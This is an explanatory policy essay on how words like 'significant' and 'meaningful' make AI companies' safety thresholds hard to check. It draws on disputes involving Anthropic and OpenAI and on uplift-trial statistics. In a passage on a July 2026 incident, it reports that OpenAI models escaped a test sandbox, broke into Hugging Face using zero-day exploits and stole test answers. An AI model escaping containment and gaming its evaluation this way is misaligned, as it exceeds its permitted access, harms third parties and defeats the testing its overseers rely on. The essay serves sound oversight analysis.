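# Making qualifier words like "meaningful" and "substantial" checkable in AI safety commitments

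## Qualifier words and the ways they can be unclear

AI companies publish commitments about how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. The strength of many of these commitments depends on a qualifier, which is a word of degree or quality such as "significant", "meaningful" or "robust". Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to people who want to build a biological weapon. Two readers can accept every test result the company publishes and still disagree about whether it must now add the safeguards.

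Most of these promises appear in a frontier safety policy, which is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and acting on dangerous results. The UK government's 2023 guide *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic pattern, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework that dates mostly from December 2023. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

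Such a policy relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the company is to strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. A threshold does not always bind a company to a fixed response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, pairs each threshold with the company's own plan and a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following alone.

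Readers usually learn which side of a threshold a model falls on from its system card, the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and safeguards. In the card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help" a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. The matching threshold in the policy uses "significantly help" and covers deploying weapons as well as making them. Anthropic probably intends the same test in both places, but readers have to assume this to match the judgment to the threshold.

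### The wording companies use

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, compares the biological thresholds of six member companies. It found slight variations on a single idea: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Uplift is the technical name for how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources used for comparison. According to the Forum, every threshold described the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

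The Forum, which speaks for the companies that wrote the thresholds, concluded that developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much should trigger further analysis or safeguards, and that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare companies. It suggested that a shared understanding of "significant" might be useful, and listed the definition of "significantly enable" among the field's open questions.

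The table below gives the wording for Anthropic and OpenAI from their 2026 documents. For the other four companies, it gives what the Forum recorded in May 2025, which is evidence of how they wrote then but may not match their current policy. The OpenAI row comes from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The same sentence appeared in the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

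| Company and date | Degree of help | Who receives it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "significantly help" | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | A "low-resourced actor" | No baseline in the threshold |
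| Microsoft ("High" level), May 2025 | "meaningful uplift" | A PhD-level expert for novel threats, a person with a STEM education for known ones | No baseline in the threshold |
| Amazon, May 2025 | "material uplift" | A person who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Meta, May 2025 | "sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Resources currently available |

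Meta is an exception to the Forum's generalization, because the text that the Forum reprinted contains none of the three words. Meta asked whether a small group gains "sufficient" capabilities to succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows. This test is somewhat firmer because it depends on an outcome, and once somebody names the workflow, a group either completes it or fails. The word "complex" is still vague. Google DeepMind, by contrast, explained one word of degree with another, so a reader had to decide what counts as significant assistance and then what counts as a substantial increase.

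### Vague, ambiguous and discretionary

People tend to call all of this wording vague, but it can fail in different ways, and the repairs differ too.

A vague word has one meaning but no clear cut-off. "Significantly help" is vague because readers agree that it means a good deal of help, but none of them can say where a good deal begins. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. The same problem arises with AI models because they improve in small steps. If each new version raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, no single version would mark the change from minor to significant help.

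Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings, so readers may apply different tests without noticing. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged, a reader could take this to mean that AI abilities improve at twice the usual rate, or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make the technology advance twice as fast. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning for version 3.1.

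Discretionary wording lets the company decide what its commitment requires, even when everyone agrees on the facts. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it tailors safety measures to a model and its deployment "as appropriate". An outsider could know everything about the model and the measures and still be unable to show that OpenAI had broken this commitment.

Ambiguity is the cheapest of these faults to mend, because the author only has to pick a reading. A vague term needs a line, or at least a decision rule, which is a statement fixed in advance of which results count as crossing the threshold. Sharper definitions do little about discretion. Either the company gives up the choice or somebody else gets to make it. (When the Forum wrote of the "ambiguity" in "significant", it was describing vagueness in the sense used here.)

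A single clause can combine these faults. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are broader than system cards, every three to six months. Its policy requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and is "significantly redacted". Under the definition, the missing passages must be ones that a reasonable external safety researcher would think important, and without which a reader cannot "meaningfully assess" the conclusions. This test is vague, but people could argue about it from evidence. However, the report counts as significantly redacted only if it is so "in the judgment of" Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), its board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board. If an outside researcher found the redactions crippling and complained, Anthropic would still be within its policy.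 At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object, which provides some check.

### What a qualifier leaves open

To test the claim "the model significantly helps people make biological weapons", for example, a reader would need answers to six questions, and the published thresholds provide some of them.

- Compared with what? The baseline is the set of resources, or the rate of progress, against which somebody measures a change. OpenAI chose the tools of 2021, while Amazon chose whatever else is public. The Forum saw merit in a fixed year. If the comparison moves forward with the technology, each new model may look only slightly better than what people already have, while the absolute danger climbs. It also thought a fixed year might prove too rigid in the long run. The Anthropic threshold that the Forum quoted in 2025 used online resources of 2023, but the version 3.4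 threshold for known weapons has no baseline.

- For whom? The same answer from a model may be worthless to a virologist and decisive for a chemistry student. The Forum found full agreement only on the need to measure help to low-skilled people. Microsoft wrote separate tests for experts, people of medium skill and people of low skill.

- At which task? Making a weapon involves getting materials, producing an agent and releasing it. A model could be a fine tutor in the second and useless for the others. The Forum itself cautioned that information may not be enough for somebody who lacks a laboratory or the dangerous materials. Amazon's wording covered both production and deployment, and added that the person must manage them "reliably".

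- By how much? This is the gap that people usually have in mind when they object to "significant". None of the six thresholds in the table puts a figure on it.

- On what evidence? The Forum thought a single test unlikely to settle the matter and considered it unclear which combination of tests would. OpenAI fixes certain scores in advance, and a model that reaches them may have crossed a threshold. The final determination then reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". So OpenAI has a decision rule for raising the alarm and none for the verdict. The burden of proof matters here as well: OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over the line because it could not rule the possibility out, which is a much lower bar than showing that the model is dangerous.

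- In whose judgement? At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Their view might differ from an outsider's even if every other question had an answer.

Replacing the qualifier with a number would answer only the question of amount. The other questions are about the rest of the sentence, so a reader of "a 30% improvement" could still ask what improved, compared with what, and for whom.

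A threshold can also describe a model's help without a qualifier. Under Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes clarify these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. "Small number" means hundreds, for example, and "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons are ones that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. People will still argue over whether a given model passes the test, but they will have the same team and the same work in mind.

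### How to estimate a risk, and how much is enough

American criminal law helps to sort these gaps. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum sentence of fifteen years in prison for a person caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Congress defined "violent felony" partly by a list of crimes and partly by a catch-all clause covering any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck that clause down as unconstitutionally vague. The lower courts had counted Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony.

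Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion rested on two uncertainties in the clause, taken together. The first was how to estimate the risk. The Court's precedents required judges to estimate the danger of the "ordinary case" of a crime, rather than consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. Nothing in the statute told them how to determine whether the ordinary owner of an illegal shotgun keeps it in a closet or is on his way to a robbery. The second uncertainty was how much risk made a crime violent. The Court had tried to give the clause a workable meaning in four cases between 2007 and 2011, but lower courts still disagreed about it.

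The government warned that the ruling would endanger dozens of other laws with phrases like "substantial risk". The Court disagreed, saying that as a general matter it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply such a standard "to real-world conduct". A jury can decide whether a particular driver created a substantial risk because it can consider the road, the speed and the weather. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, would have upheld even the catch-all clause by letting courts look at what the defendant actually did.

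The constitutional rule does not directly apply to an AI company's voluntary promises, which carry no criminal penalties, but the distinction applies well to them. Capability thresholds look more like the clause the Court rejected than like the reckless driving case. They typically depend on what a model would do for an imagined novice with an imagined amount of time and money, which the company has to estimate from proxy tests. Two people who disagree about whether the help is "significant" may therefore disagree about its size, or they may agree on its size and disagree about how much the world should tolerate. More testing can help with the first disagreement but cannot settle the second.

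*Johnson* also suggests that a drafter might start with the facts a qualifier applies to. If a word of degree is tolerable when it applies to definite facts, a policy could improve a good deal by specifying those facts, such as a trial with real participants and a set task, even if it kept the word "significant" for the result. Such trials are difficult to run, but that is a separate problem.

### Checkable wording

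A commitment is checkable if its wording would usually lead competent outsiders with the same evidence to agree on whether the company kept it. The word "usually" is there because some hard cases will remain however carefully the commitment is drafted. The definition assumes the outsiders have the same evidence because a company can word a promise clearly and still withhold the records needed to check it. A commitment can also be checkable without being a good one.

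Anthropic's early policy committed it to running its evaluations at three-month intervals. In its October 2024 review, the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It also found the definition of the interval ambiguous and rewrote it. Still, it could hardly have reported being three days late if it had promised only "regular" evaluations.

A heating clause in a lease works the same way. If a landlord promises to keep a flat "reasonably warm", the landlord and tenant can disagree about how warm that is. If the landlord promises at least 19 °C in the living room between 7 am and 11 pm, measured in the middle of the room at table height, a neighbour with a thermometer can check whether the promise is kept. A promise of 12 °C would be just as easy to check, but the flat would be too cold.

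## Disputes over whether AI companies kept their word

In three disputes between 2024 and 2026, critics accused an AI company of breaking a safety promise, and each argument depended on a few words. The first was about a promise that Anthropic may have made in private. The other two were about neighbouring entries in one table of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic and "meaningfully advance the frontier"

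In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, and its announcement described the largest model, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Several people who work on AI safety objected that Anthropic had promised not to do this. They had understood that the company would build powerful models for safety research but would not release one that beat its rivals' best, because a big advance by one developer pushes the others to hurry.

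Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The disputed words are Moskovitz's account of a private conversation, and Amodei may have put it differently.

Two other people gave first-hand accounts. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that he discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He came away thinking that the company would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, recalled unnamed Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", which they offered as a reason to worry less. His account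 appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter essay about Anthropic's retreat from other commitments.

Much of the rest of the evidence is hearsay. Nishad Singh, another early investor, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz, but the only public source for this is a third party. Zvi Mowshowitz had believed in the promise but could not find a source for it when he looked in 2024. In 2026 he acknowledged that "a lot of telephone games" might have been involved. He still blamed Anthropic because, he argued, it must have known what people believed and let them make career decisions on that basis.

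Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote by contrast that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard such a promise from any of them. He could remember only one mention of it, by an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. He wrote that staff did talk about thinking carefully before a release, but he had always taken this as a description of strategy. He attributed the belief that there had been a promise entirely to honest miscommunication. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had questioned more of the people involved, offered to bet against that explanation. Hubinger and Moskovitz could both be right, since neither took part in the other's conversations.

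Anthropic's public statements were weaker than any of these memories. On a podcast, Amodei argued against racing ahead and in favour of doing safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In March 2023 the company said it had trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This describes one decision, though a reader could easily infer a policy from it. A leaked pitch to investors seemed to contradict such a policy, since in it Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead in the laboratory while it holds back its best model.

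If Amodei did make the promise as Moskovitz remembered it, it can be read in two ways. The strict reading is that Anthropic would never release a model better than the best one already available. The loose reading is that it could release a slightly better model but would avoid a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The word "meaningfully" supports the loose reading, because it would be unnecessary in a promise never to lead at all.

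The test results could support either side. On most tests, Anthropic compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and Opus scored higher. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Readers who compared the published figures found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had a score. Opus scored about 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a figure for GPT-4 Turbo. One reader concluded from the figures that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using Opus instead of GPT-4 for a day, he found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics and decided that it advanced the frontier "at least a little".

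Anthropic later gave a more direct answer, according to a LessWrong user who asked whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The user reported that Anthropic said it had no such policy and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. If that report is accurate, the company and its critics roughly agreed about the model but disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever made a promise.

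A commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post that defended the release, had already separated three questions: what Amodei told Moskovitz, what senior staff told other people, and how far Claude 3 had moved the frontier. On the second, the commenter noted that "nobody has quotes". Habryka thought the launch announcement was enough to find Anthropic at fault, because the company had publicly claimed to do what it had promised not to do. The reply was that marketing departments exaggerate and that technical staff often disagree with them. Habryka's test is easy to apply because anyone can read an advertisement, but it would let a company release a stronger model and still count as keeping its promise if it advertised the model modestly.

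The phrase is both vague and ambiguous. "Meaningfully" has no cut-off. "Frontier" could mean the best model that anyone has released or the best that anyone has trained, and Gwern's version of the promise depends on the difference. The larger problem is that there was no agreed text to interpret. Any lead would break Bloom's version, which has no qualifier, but a small lead might not break Moskovitz's. An email or an investor memo from 2022 would have shown which words Amodei used and whether he offered them as a commitment. Without that evidence, it was not worth arguing about benchmarks. In 2026 Habryka, one of the company's most persistent critics on this point, still described the evidence as "largely private", according to Mowshowitz.

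### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

The second dispute concerned a commitment whose text was public from the start. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework attaches to that level. A misaligned model is one that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The stakes were higher than usual because a Californian law, SB 53, had required large developers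 to follow their own frameworks since January.

The argument was about the layout of a table. For each level, OpenAI lists the ability that defines it, the risks that follow, and the safeguards it will require. In condensed form, the entry for High cybersecurity looks like this:

| Ability | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations | More attacks, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Security controls |
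| | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment |
| | | Safeguards against misalignment, "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| | | Work on better policies and tools for cyberdefence |

The Midas Project read the third column as a list of things OpenAI must do whenever a model reaches High. OpenAI read across the columns, matching the misalignment safeguards to the second risk. In its view, that risk arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy, so a model without that autonomy does not need those safeguards. OpenAI conceded to Nolan that its wording was "ambiguous", and pointed out that it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which states that the extra safeguards apply when high cyber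 risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework has the same words, but in the column about risks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. The third column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard belongs to a particular risk. The procedure for choosing safeguards is also to identify the ways a harm could occur and then find measures against each one, so a harm that cannot occur needs no safeguards.

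On balance, though, the text favours the Midas Project. The entry for the misalignment safeguards already sets one condition, that the model is in large-scale internal use, and it could have listed autonomy as another but did not. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the kinds of evidence that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. That would be an odd item to include if a model without autonomy never needed the safeguards. It makes more sense if OpenAI has to address misalignment for every such model and may do so by showing that the model cannot act on its own.

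A second table in the framework, which covers abilities that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for, supports either reading. Next to long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Taken alone, the sentence requires a report for GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not the model was autonomous. But it appears in a column that lists responses to each ability, and a neighbouring entry refers to "the discovered capability", so OpenAI could argue that the column applies only after it has found the ability in question.

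The two readings differ less in practice than the accusation suggests. Under either one, OpenAI could have released the model by arguing that it lacked autonomy, but the readings differ on how much OpenAI had to show. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have needed a safeguards report arguing that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", which its internal Safety Advisory Group would then have assessed. Under OpenAI's own reading, it was enough that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, as a spokesperson told Nolan.

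That claim was also hard to check. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that its model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's reading therefore resolved the ambiguity by making the safeguards depend on a second condition, for which it had no agreed measure.

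The central fault here is the ambiguity of "in conjunction with", which is not a qualifier. Documents from before the dispute would have been more useful than further tests on the model, which could not have shown which reading was right. Such documents might include drafts of the April 2025 framework, minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, or an internal plan for the first model to reach High. If they had treated autonomy as a condition before anything depended on it, OpenAI's explanation would be much easier to accept. But the company published its clarification with the first model that needed it. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

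A regulator or a court could also have decided which interpretation to use. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

The question came up again in July, after two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. They had reportedly worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy by almost any definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition for them seemed to be met. His question was fair for the July models, but the incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that OpenAI had tested separately.

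### The July 2026 break-in and the "Critical" level

The break-in also started a dispute over whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High. On July 25, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts had told Fortune the models now appeared to be Critical.

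A model meets OpenAI's Critical definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ..." (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). The second is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Once a model is Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

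The critics thought the internally deployed model met the definition. Calvin told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" a model that did, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston also thought it met the definition on a plain reading, because it had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained together several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

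OpenAI did not answer the question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The case against the critics therefore rests mostly on the commitment's text and on a doubt that Johnston raised. He noted that the first test requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that outsiders did not know how severe the exploits used against Hugging Face were. The test might also require the most serious kind, such as an exploit that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

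"All severity levels" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model must be able to produce exploits at every level of severity, or that an exploit of any severity counts. The first reading is more natural and harder to satisfy. "Many" and "hardened" are vague. The models got out of OpenAI's test environment and into one other company, and two systems would not ordinarily be called many. But the definition concerns what a model can do, and an attack on two systems might be evidence that it could attack twenty, though nobody could tell from the incident alone. In the same table, OpenAI describes the danger even more broadly, referring to exploits "for all software".

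The critics had a better argument from the second test, which doesn't include "many" or "all severity levels". It requires a novel strategy, a hardened target and a goal stated only in general terms. The framework partly clarifies "novel", because OpenAI gives attacks "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations. The goal also seems to have been general enough, since the models were supposed to be taking a test and apparently came up with the plan to steal the answers from another company themselves. For the High level, the framework refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and for Critical it drops the "reasonably". The Critical targets must presumably be tougher, but OpenAI defines neither phrase, so readers can disagree about whether a company like Hugging Face qualifies.

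Another argument for High, which OpenAI did not make to Fortune, rests on the framework's general description of a Critical ability as one that presents a "meaningful risk" of a new route to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft of some test answers is nowhere near that. This argument has limited force, however, because the thresholds are meant to catch dangerous abilities before anyone uses them to cause such harm.

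OpenAI held much of the missing evidence. Its logs could show which flaws the models used, how severe they were and whether a person had helped at any stage. Hugging Face could describe the defences the models got through. But even full logs would properly cover only the second test. To find out whether the models could attack many hardened systems, OpenAI would have had to run them against a range of other well-defended targets in a controlled setting. The framework leaves such further work up to the company, whose Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to request deeper evaluations of a model that may be near Critical. So the definition is mostly vague, with an ambiguous phrase in its first half, and the process for applying it is discretionary.

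On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a different, unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI had classified its earlier systems as High and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider the July models Critical, but does not explain why.

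The explanation may be the burden of proof, which was lower for Astra than the one the critics took on in July by arguing that the models had met the definition. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out the Critical level for a model that had just escaped its test environment and broken into another company, it would have needed good evidence to answer yes. The framework does not specify which burden applies.

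In mid-August OpenAI did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then the company was dealing with Astra as well as the aftermath of the break-in, so the pause does not show how it had interpreted the definition in July.

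### Whether a number would have helped

People who dislike qualifiers often propose replacing them with numbers, but these cases only partly support that idea. Suppose Anthropic had promised in writing never to release a model that beat the best public one by more than two percentage points on a set of named tests. Whether Claude 3 broke that promise would still have depended on which rival it was compared with. Opus was ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 but behind GPT-4 Turbo wherever readers could compare them. The promise would have needed a rule for choosing the baseline as well as a margin. Putting the promise in writing, even with "meaningfully" left in, would have resolved more of the dispute than any number.

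OpenAI could have prevented the disagreement about GPT-5.3-Codex by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguard, or by stating that the safeguard applies regardless of autonomy. A number would not have resolved that disagreement, but it might have helped determine whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI could have set a length of task that a model must complete without help to count as autonomous, though people would then have argued about whether the tasks resembled a real attack.

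The Critical definition is the best candidate of the three. "Many" could be replaced with ten systems from a published list. Security specialists already grade software flaws from 0 to 10, so "all severity levels" could be replaced with a minimum score. Both changes would improve the first test, but the July models came closer to meeting the second. The difficult word there is "hardened", which needs a description of the defences a target must have or a list of example targets.

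In all three disputes, the timing of the company's response mattered, whatever the wording of the commitment. Anthropic reportedly denied that it had any such policy after Claude 3 was already on sale. OpenAI explained how it read the misalignment clause almost ten months after publishing its framework, and in July it postponed its answer until after a review. An outsider cannot tell whether a company has always read its promise that way or adopted the reading because it needed to. OpenAI could have removed that doubt in April 2025 by adding to each entry in its table an example of a hypothetical model and the safeguards it would require.

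## "Significant" and "meaningful" help towards weapons

Researchers can test whether a model helps people towards weapons, although no comparable test existed for whether Claude 3 had "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. They give one group the model and another group older resources, set both the same task and compare the results. In principle, a threshold like "significantly help" would then need only a rule for how large a difference between the groups counts. But that difference depends on choices researchers make before the trial starts, and companies have made those choices differently.

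Organisations disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research institute RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used it for the help that bad actors get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term in 2024, and when it did, it meant the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve people.

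### How the choices change the verdict

The choice of baseline probably makes the most difference. Suppose novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one (all numbers here are invented). With the tools of 2021, 5% of them succeed. With the best AI models of 2023, 8% do. With everything public today, including rival chatbots, 20% succeed, and with the new model 22% do. The new model's uplift is 17 percentage points over the 2021 baseline, 14 over the 2023 baseline and 2 over today's. A company that had promised to act on a gain of 10 points would have to act under either older baseline but not under today's.

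OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic (for novel weapons) use baselines similar to these. Amazon's includes public tools, which could now mean a free chatbot. Google DeepMind compares help with cyberattacks to a world "without generative AI", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

The older baselines are hard to recreate in a trial. Researchers can't give participants in 2026 the internet as it was in 2021, and people in the control group may use a chatbot at home without telling the researchers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts this among the main threats to such trials. It also notes that many thresholds refer to human ability or expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison can use AI.

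The next choices are which actors to consider and how to measure the help they get, and these choices interact. Suppose a model raises beginners' chance of completing a task from 5% to 10% and postgraduates' chance from 50% to 75%. The beginners' gain is larger as a ratio but smaller in percentage points.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points |
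| Postgraduates | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points |

The model helps beginners more if help is measured as a ratio, but it helps postgraduates five times as much if help is measured as a difference. A policy that mentions only "significant" help lets a company choose either measure after seeing the results. Neither measure alone shows which group is the greater worry, because that also depends on how many people would try. If 1,000 beginners and 20 postgraduates tried, the model would add 50 successes among the beginners and 5 among the postgraduates.

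Anterola and colleagues build this into a formula for expected harm, which they use to convert the companies' different thresholds into common units. For each route to an attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. An uplift trial can help estimate the chance of success, but it provides no information about the number of attempts and little about the harm. For cyberattacks, they fill in the formula with rough estimates. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical minimum, and they use the formula to identify what is missing. Anyone who wants to replace "significant" with a figure for biological harm therefore has to explain how they estimated the number of attempts and the harm per success.

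The ratio has its own advocates. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose it as the main measure of harmful uplift:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A U of 1 means that the model made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues give U = 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. They like the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks. If people without the model never succeed, U becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked.

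The measure works poorly when many people succeed without help and when almost none do. If more than 20% succeed without help, U can never reach 5, because success rates can't exceed 100%. A model that raised postgraduates' success rate from 50% to 100% would score only 2. If one of 50 people with the model succeeded by luck and none of 50 people without it did, the ratio would be infinite. Reporting both success rates, rather than only the ratio, would avoid most of these problems.

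Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a novice, the novice is only passing on its work. This matters for a threshold about novices because it suggests that their lack of skill no longer provides much protection.

### Two meanings of "significant"

"Significant" also has a technical meaning in statistics. A gap between two groups is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the model made no real difference. Whether a given gap is significant depends heavily on how many people take part. In the invented example, a trial with 100 beginners in each group would produce about 5 successes without the model and 10 with it, which is not significant. With 1,000 in each group, the same doubling would be significant by a wide margin.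 With a million in each group, even a rise from 5% to 5.1% would be significant.

If a company read "significantly help" in the statistical sense, its threshold would therefore depend on how many participants it could afford to test, and it could stay below the threshold by running a small trial. In policies, "significant" presumably has its everyday meaning of "large", but in a system card that reports "no significant uplift", it may have either meaning.

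Testing many measures in one trial also raises the risk of false alarms. If researchers test 20 measures at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, they should still expect about one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a level of 0.25%. Vaccaro and colleagues think such strict corrections can hide real dangers. They would report results both with and without a correction, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. When a trial finds nothing, they would also require an equivalence test, which checks whether the data show that any effect is below a limit set in advance.

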